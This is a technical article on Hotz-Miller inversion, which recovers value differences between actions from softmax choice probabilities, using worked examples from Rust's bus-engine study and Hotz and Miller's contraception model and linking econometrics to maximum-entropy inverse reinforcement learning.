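# Hotz-Miller inversion: recovering action-value differences from choice probabilities

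## The problem: observed choices, unobserved values

Hotz-Miller inversion, used in econometrics and machine learning, calculates how much better an agent considers one action than another from how often it chooses each available action. It applies to agents that choose better actions more often than worse ones but do not always choose the best. The observer does not need to know the agent's rewards. The method is named after the economists Hotz and Miller, who wanted to estimate models of people making decisions over time with less computation (*Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, 1993). Hotz, Miller and colleagues called the result an "inversion theorem" in *A simulation estimator for dynamic models of discrete choice* (1994). The same calculation appears in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from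 its behaviour.

### A decision that comes round again

In a sequential decision problem, an agent chooses repeatedly, and each choice affects the situation it will face next. Take a commuter who passes a petrol station every evening and either stops to fill the tank or drives home. Stopping takes ten minutes. Driving on saves that time tonight but leaves less fuel for tomorrow and, if the tank is nearly empty, risks a long wait at the roadside. If the probabilities of tomorrow's situation depend only on today's situation and action, the problem is called a Markov decision process. Its parts are as follows, in notation close to that of *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields.

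| Term | Formula | The commuter |
|---|---|---|
| State | $s$ | The fuel in the tank this evening |
| Action | $a$ | Fill up, or drive home |
| Transition probability | $p(s' \mid s,a)$ | The chance that a quarter tank tonight, with no stop, becomes an eighth tomorrow |
| Reward | $r(s,a)$ | Minus ten for ten minutes at the pump; far less than that for running dry |
| Discount factor | $0<\beta<1$; a payoff $t$ steps ahead counts $\beta^t$ | How heavily next week's stop weighs tonight |
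| Policy | $\pi(a \mid s)$, with $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)=1$ | On a quarter tank, stops on 73 evenings in 100 |
| Action value | $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$ | Ten minutes lost tonight, plus all that follows from a full tank |
| State value | $V(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)$, if the agent always takes the best action | What a quarter tank is worth before the commuter decides |

Econometricians call $\pi(a \mid s)$ the conditional choice probability and $Q(s,a)$ the choice-specific value. The observer sees states and actions, and with enough data can usually estimate the transition probabilities. The observer does not see the reward, $Q$ or $V$.

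In the last two rows of the table, $Q$ depends on the value of tomorrow's state, which depends on tomorrow's $Q$. Substituting one row into the other gives Bellman's equation. A computer can solve it by starting from any guess at $V$ and recalculating until the numbers settle, which they must because $\beta$ is below 1. Working out behaviour from rewards therefore requires solving the problem for every state at once.

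### Why a perfect agent reveals little

Suppose the commuter never errs and looks only at the fuel gauge. With a quarter tank, this commuter always stops, whether stopping is better by three minutes or by thirty. The observer learns which action is best in that state, but not by how much. If there were a third action, the observer also wouldn't learn how the other two rank. Watching the commuter at other fuel levels helps a little. The two actions must be about equally good at the level where the commuter switches from driving on to stopping, but that level is the only number the observer gets from the entire policy.

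The best-known empirical example of this problem in the literature is Rust (1987), *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, which studied Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, for each bus, Zurcher either kept the engine and paid for ordinary upkeep or replaced it with a rebuilt one, at about $8,000 on average. The state is the mileage since the last replacement. Operating costs rise with mileage, and they include the goodwill the company loses when a bus breaks down with passengers on board, which does not appear in its accounts. Rust wanted to infer these costs from Zurcher's replacement decisions.

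In the simplest version of the model, mileage is the only relevant information about an engine, and Zurcher minimises expected discounted costs. His optimal rule is to replace the engine once it reaches a threshold mileage. As Rust pointed out, that single number fully describes Zurcher's behaviour in such a model, so an observer can recover at most one parameter of the cost function.

The records do not fit a threshold rule. Zurcher gave Rust the maintenance histories of 162 buses from December 1974, or the purchase of the bus if later, to May 1985. They include 124 engine replacements, at mileages from 82,400 to 387,300. Under a threshold rule, the probability of keeping an engine above the threshold or replacing one below it is zero, so a single engine on the wrong side makes the probability of the whole record zero. If that happens for every set of trial costs, the observer has no way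 to choose among them. Rust called this problem statistical degeneracy, and it arises in any model in which the observer sees everything that the optimal agent sees.

Rust made the randomness in choices part of the problem that the agent solves. He thought it inconsistent to solve for the perfect rule and then add a random error to it, since that describes a man who plans on the assumption that he will act optimally and then departs from the plan at random. In Rust's model, Zurcher knows things that the odometer does not show, such as that a driver has reported the bus running smoothly or that every service bay in the workshop is occupied. His choice is definite given all that he knows, but someone who knows only the mileage can only assign it a probability.

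### Graded choice

Probabilities can carry the distances that a perfect agent's choices hide. The rule that most of this literature uses is the softmax, which econometricians call the logit:

$$\pi(a \mid s)=\frac{\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{a'}\exp\{Q(s,a')/\sigma\}}$$

The agent takes each action with some positive probability, which rises with the action's value. The temperature $\sigma$, measured in the same units as $Q$, sets how sharply it rises. Suppose stopping on a quarter tank is three minutes better than driving on. If $\sigma$ is three minutes, the commuter stops on 73 evenings in 100. If $\sigma$ is one minute, the commuter stops on 95, and if it is thirty minutes, on 52 or 53, which is close to a coin toss. As $\sigma$ falls towards zero, the rule approaches the perfect agent's, and as $\sigma$ grows without limit, all actions become equally likely.

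If $\sigma$ stays at three minutes and the lead of stopping doubles to six, the commuter stops on 88 evenings out of 100 instead of 73. A perfect commuter would have stopped on all 100 in both cases. Because each lead produces a different frequency, an observer can recover the lead from the frequency, using a formula derived in the next section. The observer can recover only leads, because adding the same amount to the value of both actions would leave the frequencies unchanged. Even so, the frequencies provide much more information than a perfect commuter's choices. In a problem with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, a policy of this kind contains $|S|(|A|-1)$ free numbers. With ten fuel levels and two actions, the observer gets ten probabilities, compared with one switching point from the perfect commuter.

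This inference requires mistakes to become rarer as the loss from them grows; randomness alone is not enough. For example, agents trained by trial and error often use a rule called ε-greedy, under which the agent takes the action it rates best with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks one of the others at random. Its choice frequencies are the same whether the best action leads by three minutes or thirty, so an observer cannot use them to tell how large the lead is.

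Rust's model fixes replacement costs only relative to the temperature $\sigma$, so he matched them to the $9,499 that an engine for the newer buses cost. That puts $\sigma$ at about $810, so an action that was better by $810 was about 2.7 times as likely as the alternative. Rust also showed Zurcher several curves of the monthly probability of replacement against mileage, each derived from a different cost function, and asked which best represented his own behaviour. Zurcher picked the ones that level off at 7 or 8 per cent after 350,000 miles. This check relies on one man's judgment of his own behaviour, but few studies of this kind can ask their subject.

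### How the idea developed

The softmax rule entered econometrics as a model of people who choose once among several alternatives, in McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, described conditional logit as the most widely used method for data on such choices. They attributed its wide use to its computational simplicity, but complained that it was often unrealistic because the odds between two options never depend on which other options are available.

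Rust extended the rule to sequential choice by replacing the immediate payoff in the formula with $Q(s,a)$. McFadden's model is the special case in which today's choice has no effect on tomorrow's state. Computing $Q$ from a trial reward requires solving the decision problem first, so Rust's method, the nested fixed point algorithm, has two loops. The outer loop sets trial costs, and the inner loop solves the Bellman equation under those costs for all 90 mileage bands and computes the choice probabilities. The program then computes the likelihood of Zurcher's actual decisions, adjusts the costs and repeats the process. On an IBM PC, the inner solution took about a minute, and a full evaluation on some 16,000 monthly observations took about four minutes.

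Four minutes was bearable when the state was a single number. But Rawat and Rust note that the arithmetic in Rust's solution method grows with the cube of the number of states. Each added variable multiplies the number of states, so five variables with ten values each make 100,000. According to Hotz and Miller, the amount of computation had deterred researchers from using any but the simplest models and from trying alternatives.

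Hotz and Miller's own application was computationally demanding. Using a 1975 survey of married couples in the United States, they modelled the choice between no contraception, a temporary method and sterilisation, where the state includes the couple's whole history of births along with ages and education. They reduced the computation by noticing that the data already contain the solution to the couples' problem. For example, a researcher can learn how couples with two children value sterilisation against staying fertile by counting how often they choose it. Hotz and Miller proved that, for any given history, the mapping from value differences to choice probabilities is invertible. They used this inversion, which now carries their names, to build an estimator. They could estimate the probabilities from the sample, convert them into the future values that the model needs, and search over trial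 parameters without solving the decision problem at each one.

Computer scientists derived the same formulas in a different way. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues used GPS records of drivers' routes to look for the most random distribution of behaviour that still matched what the drivers did on average. They measured randomness by entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. The solution is again an exponential rule, and Ziebart's 2010 work extended it properly to problems in which actions have uncertain outcomes. Rawat and Rust show that an agent that receives a bonus for entropy has the same choice probabilities, and the same equation for its values, as an agent in Rust's model. The reasons why the agent's choices vary are quite different in the two models, and the section after next discusses them.

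### What an observer wants to know

Economists mostly want to answer "what if" questions. The price of a replacement engine had hardly changed in Rust's data, so correlating replacements with prices could not predict how Zurcher would respond to a much higher price. Once Rust had estimated the costs, he could solve the problem again at any price and trace out a demand curve. He did so for two versions of Zurcher, one who looks ahead ($\beta=0.9999$ per month) and one who considers only the current month ($\beta=0$). The two curves agree at the actual price but differ at all others, and the short-sighted Zurcher is much more sensitive to price.

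The forward-looking version fitted the pooled records significantly better under Rust's preferred simple cost functions, but the advantage shrank as he made the cost function more general. In *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, Ferrall (2023) resolved some discrepancies in how the data had been passed down and reran the tests. The new estimates differ modestly from Rust's, and the p-values are essentially the same.

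Those curves required more than value differences, because a new engine price changes $Q$ itself. An observer who wants to predict behaviour under changed conditions usually has to recover the reward as well. The differences are enough to show how strongly an agent prefers one action to another under current conditions.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually infers a reward so that a machine can use it. For example, a good route trades off time against hills, scenery and safety. Nobody knows how to write down the reward for such a route, but drivers reveal it in the routes they take. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. They believe it is the largest published application of its kind.

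The observed agent may also be an AI system. The observer then wants to know what the system favours, how strongly, and whether it would act the same way in untested circumstances. Data are easier to collect here, because an engineer can often put the system into the same state thousands of times or read its action probabilities directly, whereas Rust had data on one superintendent and 124 replaced engines.

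## From log probabilities to value differences

Suppose an observer knows the exact probability of every action in every state, as an engineer can when an AI system outputs its action probabilities. The observer can then subtract one action's log probability from another's in the same state to get the difference in their values. A later section covers observers who must estimate the probabilities from a limited number of choices.

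### The derivation

The starting point is the softmax rule of the previous section:

$$\pi(a \mid s)=\frac{\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{a'}\exp\{Q(s,a')/\sigma\}}$$

Take the natural logarithm of both sides and multiply by $\sigma$. The fraction becomes a subtraction, and the logarithm undoes the exponential in the numerator:

$$\sigma\log\pi(a \mid s)=Q(s,a)-\sigma\log\sum_{a'}\exp\{Q(s,a')/\sigma\}$$

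The last term is a sum over all the actions available in $s$, so it is the same number whichever action $a$ stands for. Call it $V(s)$. Then

$$\sigma\log\pi(a \mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

The right-hand side is the soft advantage of action $a$. For another action $b$ in the same state, the same line reads $\sigma\log\pi(b \mid s)=Q(s,b)-V(s)$. Subtract it from the line for $a$, and $V(s)$ cancels:

$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)=\sigma\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)}$$

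This is the Hotz-Miller inversion for softmax choices. The commuter with a quarter tank stopped on 73 evenings in 100 at a temperature of three minutes. The ratio of stopping to driving on is 73 to 27, or 2.70. Its natural logarithm is 0.995, which multiplied by the temperature gives a value difference of 2.98 minutes. The true difference was three minutes, and the estimate is 0.02 minutes lower because the frequency was rounded to a whole number of evenings.

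With two actions there is a quicker derivation, which Ransom teaches to economics students in *Estimating Dynamic Models Without Solving Value Functions*. Dividing one softmax probability by the other cancels their shared denominator and leaves $\exp\{[Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)]/\sigma\}$. Taking the logarithm then gives the value difference divided by $\sigma$.

The derivation doesn't use the reward, the transition probabilities or the discount factor. They affect $Q$, but the agent has already taken them into account in choosing, so an observer can recover the value difference without knowing them. The observer also doesn't need data from any other state. Zurcher's choice probabilities at one mileage, for example, are enough to give the value difference at that mileage. This difference is in value as the agent sees it. If the commuter wrongly believes that the fuel gauge reads high, the three minutes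 include the effect of that belief.

Hotz and Miller's theorem covers many distributions of the randomness in choices but gives no formula for the inverse. When choices are softmax, as in the paper's worked example of sterilisation, the inverse is the logarithm of a ratio of choice probabilities. The paper's "conditional valuation function" covers only future payoffs, so the action value $Q$ is that function plus the current payoff.

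### Three actions

Suppose an agent in some state takes action $a$ with probability 0.6, $b$ with probability 0.3 and $c$ with probability 0.1, and that $\sigma=1$.

| Comparison | Ratio of probabilities | Value difference |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ over $b$ | 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 | log 2 = 0.693 |
| $b$ over $c$ | 0.3 / 0.1 = 3 | log 3 = 1.099 |
| $a$ over $c$ | 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 | log 6 = 1.792 |

The difference in log probability between $a$ and $b$ plus the difference between $b$ and $c$ equals the difference between $a$ and $c$, because multiplying probability ratios adds their logarithms. Any two of these differences therefore determine the third. With ten actions there are 45 pairs, but the nine differences from a single baseline action determine all of them.

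The differences add up in this way for any three positive probabilities, so their doing so is not evidence that the agent follows the softmax rule. For example, suppose an ε-greedy agent picks its favourite action with probability 0.9 and each of two others with probability 0.05. The inversion returns a lead of 2.890 for the favourite and a tie between the others. These numbers also add up, but they reflect only $\varepsilon$.

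Value differences depend on ratios of probabilities, so equal changes in percentage points can imply very different changes in value. With two actions and $\sigma=1$, raising one action's probability from 50 to 60 per cent requires a value difference of 0.405. Raising it from 89 to 99 per cent requires a further 2.504, about six times as much. Every tenfold increase in the odds adds $2.303\,\sigma$ to the difference. If an action has zero probability, the formula gives an infinite difference. A softmax agent with finite action values never assigns zero probability to an action, but the perfect commuter of the previous section always does.

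The calculation also runs backwards. Given the differences and $\sigma$, the observer can recover the probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s)=\frac{1}{\sum_{b}\exp\{-[Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)]/\sigma\}}$$

For action $a$ in the example, the sum is $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac16=\tfrac53$, and its reciprocal is 0.6. Once $\sigma$ is known, the probabilities and the differences contain the same information.

### The term that cancels

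$V(s)$ drops out of the inversion, but it has a meaning of its own. The previous section defined the state value as the largest $Q(s,a)$, which is right for an agent that always takes the best action. A soft-optimal agent is one whose action values allow for the fact that its future choices will be noisy too, or that it will earn a bonus for randomising. For such an agent, the value of being in a state before choosing is

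$$V(s)=\sigma\log\sum_{a}\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}$$

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, bounds this expression between the largest action value and that value plus $\sigma\log|A|$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. As $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, the expression therefore converges to the largest action value, which matches the earlier definition.

In the three-action example, the soft advantages are the logarithms of the probabilities: −0.511, −1.204 and −2.303. All are negative, even for the best action, because the soft advantage compares an action with $V(s)$, which includes what the agent gains from its private information or from the bonus for randomising (both explained in the next section). In the example this gain is 0.898, so $V(s)$ lies 0.898 above the average action value and 0.511 above the best one. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, an action's advantage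 usually means its lead over the agent's average choice, so some actions have positive advantages.

The identity can be rearranged as $V(s)=Q(s,a)-\sigma\log\pi(a \mid s)$. The right-hand side is the same for every action, because an action with a lower value also has a lower probability, and the logarithmic term exactly offsets the difference in value. Given $\sigma$, the value and probability of any one action are therefore enough to compute the value of the state.

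Ransom uses this to explain how Hotz and Miller avoided solving the couples' problem. In their worked example, a couple that sterilises has no more births or decisions ahead, so the value of sterilising is the sum of future payoffs from the children they already have. A couple that waits will face the same choice next year, and the value of reaching next year with the choice still open is that sum minus $\sigma$ times the logarithm of the probability of sterilising then. A researcher can estimate that probability from a survey. If 60 per cent of couples in that position sterilise, the open choice is worth $0.511\,\sigma$ more than being bound to sterilise, and if 10 per cent do, it is worth $2.303\,\sigma$ more.

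### Two states

Everything so far concerns a single state. The following example has two states, two actions and $\sigma=1$, and later sections add rewards and transitions to it.

| State | $\pi(a_0 \mid s)$ | $\pi(a_1 \mid s)$ | $Q(s,a_1)-Q(s,a_0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | log 4 = 1.386 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | log 1 = 0 |

In state 1 the agent considers $a_1$ better by 1.386, and in state 2 it is indifferent. If the temperature is the same in both states, an observer can also conclude that the choice matters more to the agent in state 1.

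The observer cannot tell which state the agent prefers, because all three sets of action values below produce exactly the probabilities in the table above.

| | $Q(1,a_0)$ | $Q(1,a_1)$ | $Q(2,a_0)$ | $Q(2,a_1)$ | $V(1)$ | $V(2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0 | 1.386 | 0 | 0 | 1.609 | 0.693 |
| Set B | 0 | 1.386 | 50 | 50 | 1.609 | 50.693 |
| Set C | 20 | 21.386 | 0 | 0 | 21.609 | 0.693 |

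An agent with the values in set B would give up a great deal to get from state 1 to state 2, and an agent with the values in set C would give up a great deal to go the other way. If the reward is unknown, the Bellman equation can't rule out either set, because each is correct for some reward.

### What the probabilities leave open

Adding the same number to every action value in a state leaves the choice frequencies unchanged. Kang proves this by showing that $V(s)$ rises by the same number. This number can differ from state to state, so the observer cannot recover the level of $Q$ in any state or compare action values across states.

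More data would not reveal the levels. Kang considers an analyst with unlimited data who searches all possible functions $Q$ for the one that makes the observed choices most likely. Every function whose softmax equals the agent's policy maximizes this likelihood, and these functions differ only in their levels. The agent's choices carry no information about the levels because, as Hotz and colleagues point out, the optimal decision depends only on the differences in expected lifetime utility between actions.

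The level of the action values depends partly on a technical convention. Economists who derive the softmax from random shocks to each action's value can give those shocks a mean of zero, or use the standard form of the distribution, whose mean is $0.577\,\sigma$. By Kang's formula, switching from one to the other shifts every action value by $\beta/(1-\beta)$ times the mean. With the monthly discount factor of 0.9999 that Rust used for Zurcher, the shift is about $5{,}770\,\sigma$. That is about $4.7 million at $810 per unit of $\sigma$, but because every action value shifts equally, no decision about a bus engine changes.

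An observer can calculate soft advantages from the choice probabilities alone, but comparing them across states does not show where an action is worth more, because each is relative to the value of its own state. In the two-state example, $a_1$ has a soft advantage of −0.223 in state 1 and −0.693 in state 2, but it is not necessarily worth less in state 2. Soft advantages also depend on the number of available actions. An agent that is indifferent among a hundred actions has a soft advantage of −4.605 for each.

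When the temperature $\sigma$ is unknown, the unit of measurement is also lost, because the choice probabilities determine only the value difference divided by $\sigma$. Doubling $\sigma$ and all the action values leaves the agent's behavior unchanged, so two agents with identical choice frequencies may have very different amounts at stake. Kang sets $\sigma$ to 1, and Rawat and Rust do so implicitly by omitting it from the inversion. The recovered differences are then in units of the agent's temperature. Odds of 4 to 1 imply a difference of 1.386 such units for any softmax agent, which would be about $1,120 for Zurcher and a little over four minutes for a commuter with a temperature of three minutes.

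Even when the temperature $\sigma$ is unknown, the choice probabilities determine the ranking of the actions in each state and the ratios between their value differences. They also determine the ratios between differences in separate states, provided that the temperature is the same in those states. In the three-action example, the lead of $b$ over $c$ is 1.58 times the lead of $a$ over $b$ at any temperature.

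The inversion turns a policy's $|S|(|A|-1)$ free probabilities into the same number of value differences. There are $|S||A|$ action values, so the differences leave $|S|$ numbers undetermined, one overall level of the action values for each state.

| Problem | Action values | Value differences recovered | Levels missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, three actions | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Two states, two actions | 4 | 2 | 2 |
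| Zurcher: 90 mileage bands, two actions | 180 | 90 | 90 |

If $\sigma$ is unknown, the observer also lacks one number for the scale of the whole table.

### Why a value difference is not a reward difference

An action value includes what the action leads to, so a difference between two action values does too. Writing out the definition of $Q$ for both actions and subtracting gives

$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)=\big[r(s,a)-r(s,b)\big]+\beta\sum_{s'}\big[p(s' \mid s,a)-p(s' \mid s,b)\big]V(s')$$

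The first bracket is the difference in immediate reward, and the sum is the difference in what the agent can expect afterwards. The inversion recovers only their total. In Kang's account, behaviour shows which actions look better than others in the same state, but not how much of an action's appeal comes from immediate reward and how much from what follows.

For the commuter, stopping is three minutes better than driving on, even though it loses ten minutes tonight. If driving on loses nothing tonight, a full tank must be worth thirteen minutes of future time. Suppose a second commuter likes the coffee at the petrol station, so stopping feels like a loss of only two minutes. This commuter also worries less about running dry, so a full tank is worth only five. Stopping is again three minutes better than driving on, so at the same temperature the second commuter also stops on 73 evenings in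 100.

The observer cannot separate the two parts because, as before, the levels of the values are lost. The sum in the formula contains the values of different states, and the observer does not know how those compare. Shifting every state's value by the same amount would do no harm, because each action's transition probabilities add up to one and the shift would cancel in the difference between actions. But the shifts can differ between states, and then they need not cancel. According to the Caltech lecture notes *Hotz-Miller approach*, the observer now needs Bellman's equation, the transition probabilities and an assumption about the payoff of one action. A later section carries out this step.

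Value differences equal reward differences when the agent gives no weight to the future ($\beta=0$) or when both actions lead to the same states with the same probabilities. As an example of the second case, a commuter choosing between two petrol stations on opposite sides of the road will drive home with a full tank either way, so the choice frequencies depend only on how many minutes each stop takes tonight.

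At the other extreme, the value difference can come entirely from future payoffs. In Hotz and Miller's worked example, a couple's payoff in any year depends only on how many children they already have, apart from random variation. Sterilising and waiting therefore bring the same expected payoff this year. If nine in ten couples wait, the value difference is $2.197\,\sigma$ in favour of waiting, even though the reward difference is zero.

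Zurcher's engines fall in between, and a rough calculation with Rust's figures shows how far the difference in value can be from the immediate cost. On the curves that Zurcher picked, he replaces a very old engine with a probability of 7 or 8 per cent a month. The odds in favour of keeping it are about 12 to 1, so the log odds are about 2.5. At $810 for each unit of $\sigma$, keeping the engine is better by roughly $2,000. But a replacement cost $9,499, less whatever it saved on that month's running costs. If the monthly saving was small, Zurcher must have expected a new engine to save the company about $7,500 in later months. Treating the $2,000 as the immediate cost of replacement would then understate that cost by a factor of almost five.

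## Two sources of the softmax rule: random shocks and an entropy bonus

The softmax rule follows from two accounts of why an agent's choices vary. In the econometric account, the agent always takes the best action at that moment, but the observer cannot see everything that makes it best. In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the agent randomises because its objective includes a bonus for doing so. Both accounts give the same choice probabilities and the same state value $V(s)$, which is given by the log-sum formula in the previous section.

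### Shocks that only the agent sees

The commuter's choice also depends on things that vary from evening to evening and don't show on the fuel gauge, such as rain, a queue at the pump, or a call to make. Let $\varepsilon(a)$ be the amount, positive or negative, that these add to the value of action $a$ tonight. The commuter knows the shocks $\varepsilon(a)$ before choosing and takes the action with the largest $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$.

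Rawat and Rust derive the softmax rule from assumptions about the shocks that amount to the following.

| Assumption | What it does |
|---|---|
| The shock adds to the reward: the agent receives $r(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$ | A shock worth two minutes raises the action's total by two minutes, so the agent compares $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$ |
| Given the next state, the next shocks do not depend on today's, and today's shocks affect the next state only through the action | $Q(s,a)$ is the same number whatever today's shocks are |
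| Shocks are independent across actions | The probability that every total lies below some level is the product of the separate probabilities |
| Each shock has a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and the same scale $\sigma$ | That product has a simple form, which gives exact formulas for $\pi(a \mid s)$ and $V(s)$ |

The second assumption would fail for Zurcher if a bus that runs smoothly this month will probably run smoothly next month. The value of keeping its engine would then depend on this month's shock as well as the mileage, so no single $Q(s,a)$ would describe the choice.

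A Gumbel shock falls below a level $x$ with probability $\exp\{-\exp[-(x-\delta)/\sigma]\}$, where $\delta$ sets the location of the distribution. The mean is $\delta+0.577\,\sigma$, so a mean of zero requires $\delta=-0.577\,\sigma$. The distribution is skewed to the right, so large positive shocks are more common than large negative ones.

The first step is to find the distribution of the best total. It lies below $x$ only if every action's total does, so the probabilities multiply, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents:

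$$P\Big(\max_a\,[Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)]\le x\Big)=\exp\Big\{-e^{-(x-\delta)/\sigma}\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}\Big\}$$

The maximum over actions of $Q(s,a)$ plus its shock also has a Gumbel distribution with the same scale as the shocks. Its location exceeds that of a single shock by $\sigma\log\sum_a\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}$, which is also its mean because the shocks have mean zero. This mean is the state value $V(s)$, the value the agent expects from the best action before it learns tonight's shocks.

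The second step is to find the probability that a particular action wins. Action $a$ wins with a total of $x$ if its own total is $x$ and all the others are lower. Multiplying the density of the first event by the probability of the second gives

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}\;e^{-(x-\delta)/\sigma}\;P\Big(\max_b\,[Q(s,b)+\varepsilon(b)]\le x\Big)$$

Only the factor $e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}$ differs between actions, so at every level $x$ each action's chance of being chosen is proportional to its factor. Adding up over all levels preserves these proportions. Dividing each action's factor by the sum of all the actions' factors gives the softmax rule.

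According to Rawat and Rust, researchers assume that the shocks are Gumbel and independent over time largely to save computation. With normally distributed shocks, for example, neither the choice probabilities nor $V(s)$ has a closed-form expression. A later section covers inversion under other distributions.

Assuming that shocks are independent across actions also has a drawback. Suppose the petrol station adds a second pump, identical to the first, and the observer counts it as a separate action. The softmax rule then predicts that the commuter drives on about 16 evenings in 100 instead of 27, because the second pump gets its own shock, which gives stopping another chance to be the best choice. In reality, the commuter's reasons for not stopping, such as rain or a call, would apply to both pumps.

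### A bonus for randomising

The second derivation has no shocks. The agent chooses action probabilities instead of a single action, and each period it receives the reward plus $\sigma$ times the entropy of those probabilities, $-\sum_a\pi(a \mid s)\log\pi(a \mid s)$. The entropy is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and reaches its maximum, $\log|A|$, when all actions are equally likely.

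In state $s$ the agent looks for probabilities $q(a)$ that solve

$$\max_q\;\sum_a q(a)\,Q(s,a)-\sigma\sum_a q(a)\log q(a)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a q(a)=1$$

where $Q(s,a)$ already includes the bonuses that the agent expects to collect in later states. To handle the constraint, subtract $\eta\,(\sum_a q(a)-1)$ from the objective, where $\eta$ is a Lagrange multiplier, and set the derivative with respect to each $q(a)$ to zero:

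$$Q(s,a)-\sigma\log q(a)-\sigma-\eta=0$$

Solving for $q(a)$ gives $\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}$ times a factor that is the same for every action. The probabilities must sum to one, so that factor is one over the sum of the exponentials, which gives the softmax rule. The objective is strictly concave, so this maximizer is unique. Substituting it back into the objective gives $\sigma\log\sum_a\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}$, the same $V(s)$ as before.

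To illustrate the trade-off, suppose driving on is worth 0 to the commuter and stopping is worth 3 minutes, and $\sigma$ is also 3 minutes.

| Evenings in 100 with a stop | Expected action value | Entropy bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.50 | 2.08 | 3.58 |
| 73 | 2.19 | 1.75 | 3.94 |
| 90 | 2.70 | 0.98 | 3.68 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |

An agent with this objective gives every action a positive probability. As an action's probability approaches zero, the entropy gained per unit of added probability grows without limit, so the bonus eventually outweighs any finite loss of value.

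Engineers add this bonus to the objectives of some artificial agents. Ordinary Q-learning, which learns action values by trial and error, has to keep trying every action to learn, although the best policy would not. Rawat and Rust describe how Haarnoja and colleagues resolved this conflict in 2017 with soft Q-learning, in which the entropy bonus makes it optimal to keep trying every action.

In inverse reinforcement learning the bonus arises differently, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) show step by step in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Ziebart looked for the most random policy that matches the recorded trips on average, on the principle that a model should assume no more structure than the data require. Each average that the policy must match, such as distance driven or hills climbed, constrains one feature of behaviour and again has its own Lagrange multiplier.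 For any fixed multipliers, the remaining problem is to maximise expected reward plus an entropy bonus of weight one, where the reward is the sum of the features weighted by their multipliers.

The reward in this derivation begins as a set of multipliers that force the model to match the data. Gleave and Toyer call it "(somewhat) justified" to interpret them as reward weights, since the equations resemble Bellman's. The entropy describes how little the observer assumes about the drivers, so the argument doesn't require them to enjoy being unpredictable.

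### Why the two derivations agree

Shocks with a mean of zero might seem unable to add anything to the agent's payoff on average. But the agent chooses after seeing them, so the shock on the action it takes tends to be favourable. In the shock derivation, the actions' chances of winning were in the same proportions at every level of the winning total. Knowing which action won therefore reveals nothing about how high the winning total was, and its average is $V(s)$ whichever action the agent took. Subtracting $Q(s,a)$ leaves the average shock on the chosen action:

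$$E[\varepsilon(a)\mid a\text{ chosen in }s]=V(s)-Q(s,a)=-\sigma\log\pi(a \mid s)$$

The rarer an action, the larger the average shock to it when it is chosen. The shock to stopping averages 0.94 minutes on evenings when the commuter stops, while the shock to driving on averages 3.94 minutes on the rarer evenings when the commuter drives on. The difference of exactly three minutes makes up for the lower action value of driving on. In the 7 or 8 months out of 100 when Zurcher replaces a very old engine, the unseen reasons for doing so must be worth about $2,100 on average.

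Weighting each of these average shocks by how often the agent takes the action gives

$$\sum_a\pi(a \mid s)\,[-\sigma\log\pi(a \mid s)]$$

which is $\sigma$ times the entropy of the policy. In the commuter's case it is 1.75 minutes, the figure in the bonus column of the table. What an agent in the first model gains from acting on its private information is therefore equal, state by state, to what an agent in the second model receives for randomising.

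Kang states the result as a theorem. Take two agents with the same states, actions, transition probabilities, starting distribution, reward and discount factor. One faces independent Gumbel shocks with a mean of zero and a scale of one, and the other receives an entropy bonus with a weight of one. Three equations then describe both agents. The first is the softmax rule. The other two are equivalent ways of writing the Bellman equation, given here with a general $\sigma$:

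$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s,a)\;\sigma\log\sum_{a'}\exp\{Q(s',a')/\sigma\}$$

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s,a)\sum_{a'}\pi(a' \mid s')\,[Q(s',a')-\sigma\log\pi(a' \mid s')]$$

In the second of these, the term $-\sigma\log\pi(a' \mid s')$ is the expected shock on next period's choice for the agent with random shocks, and next period's bonus for the agent with an entropy bonus.

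Kang completes the proof by showing that the Bellman equation has only one solution. If two trial sets of action values differ by at most $d$, their log-sums also differ by at most $d$, and discounting reduces the difference to at most $\beta d$. Repeating the calculation shrinks the difference toward zero, so both agents have the same $Q$, the same policy and the same probability of every sequence of states and actions.

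The theorem depends on two normalisations. The scale of the shocks must equal the weight on entropy, since each is the temperature in its own model. The shocks must also have a mean of zero for the two models to have equal action values. A nonzero mean shifts all action values by the same amount, as the previous section described, and doesn't affect the policy.

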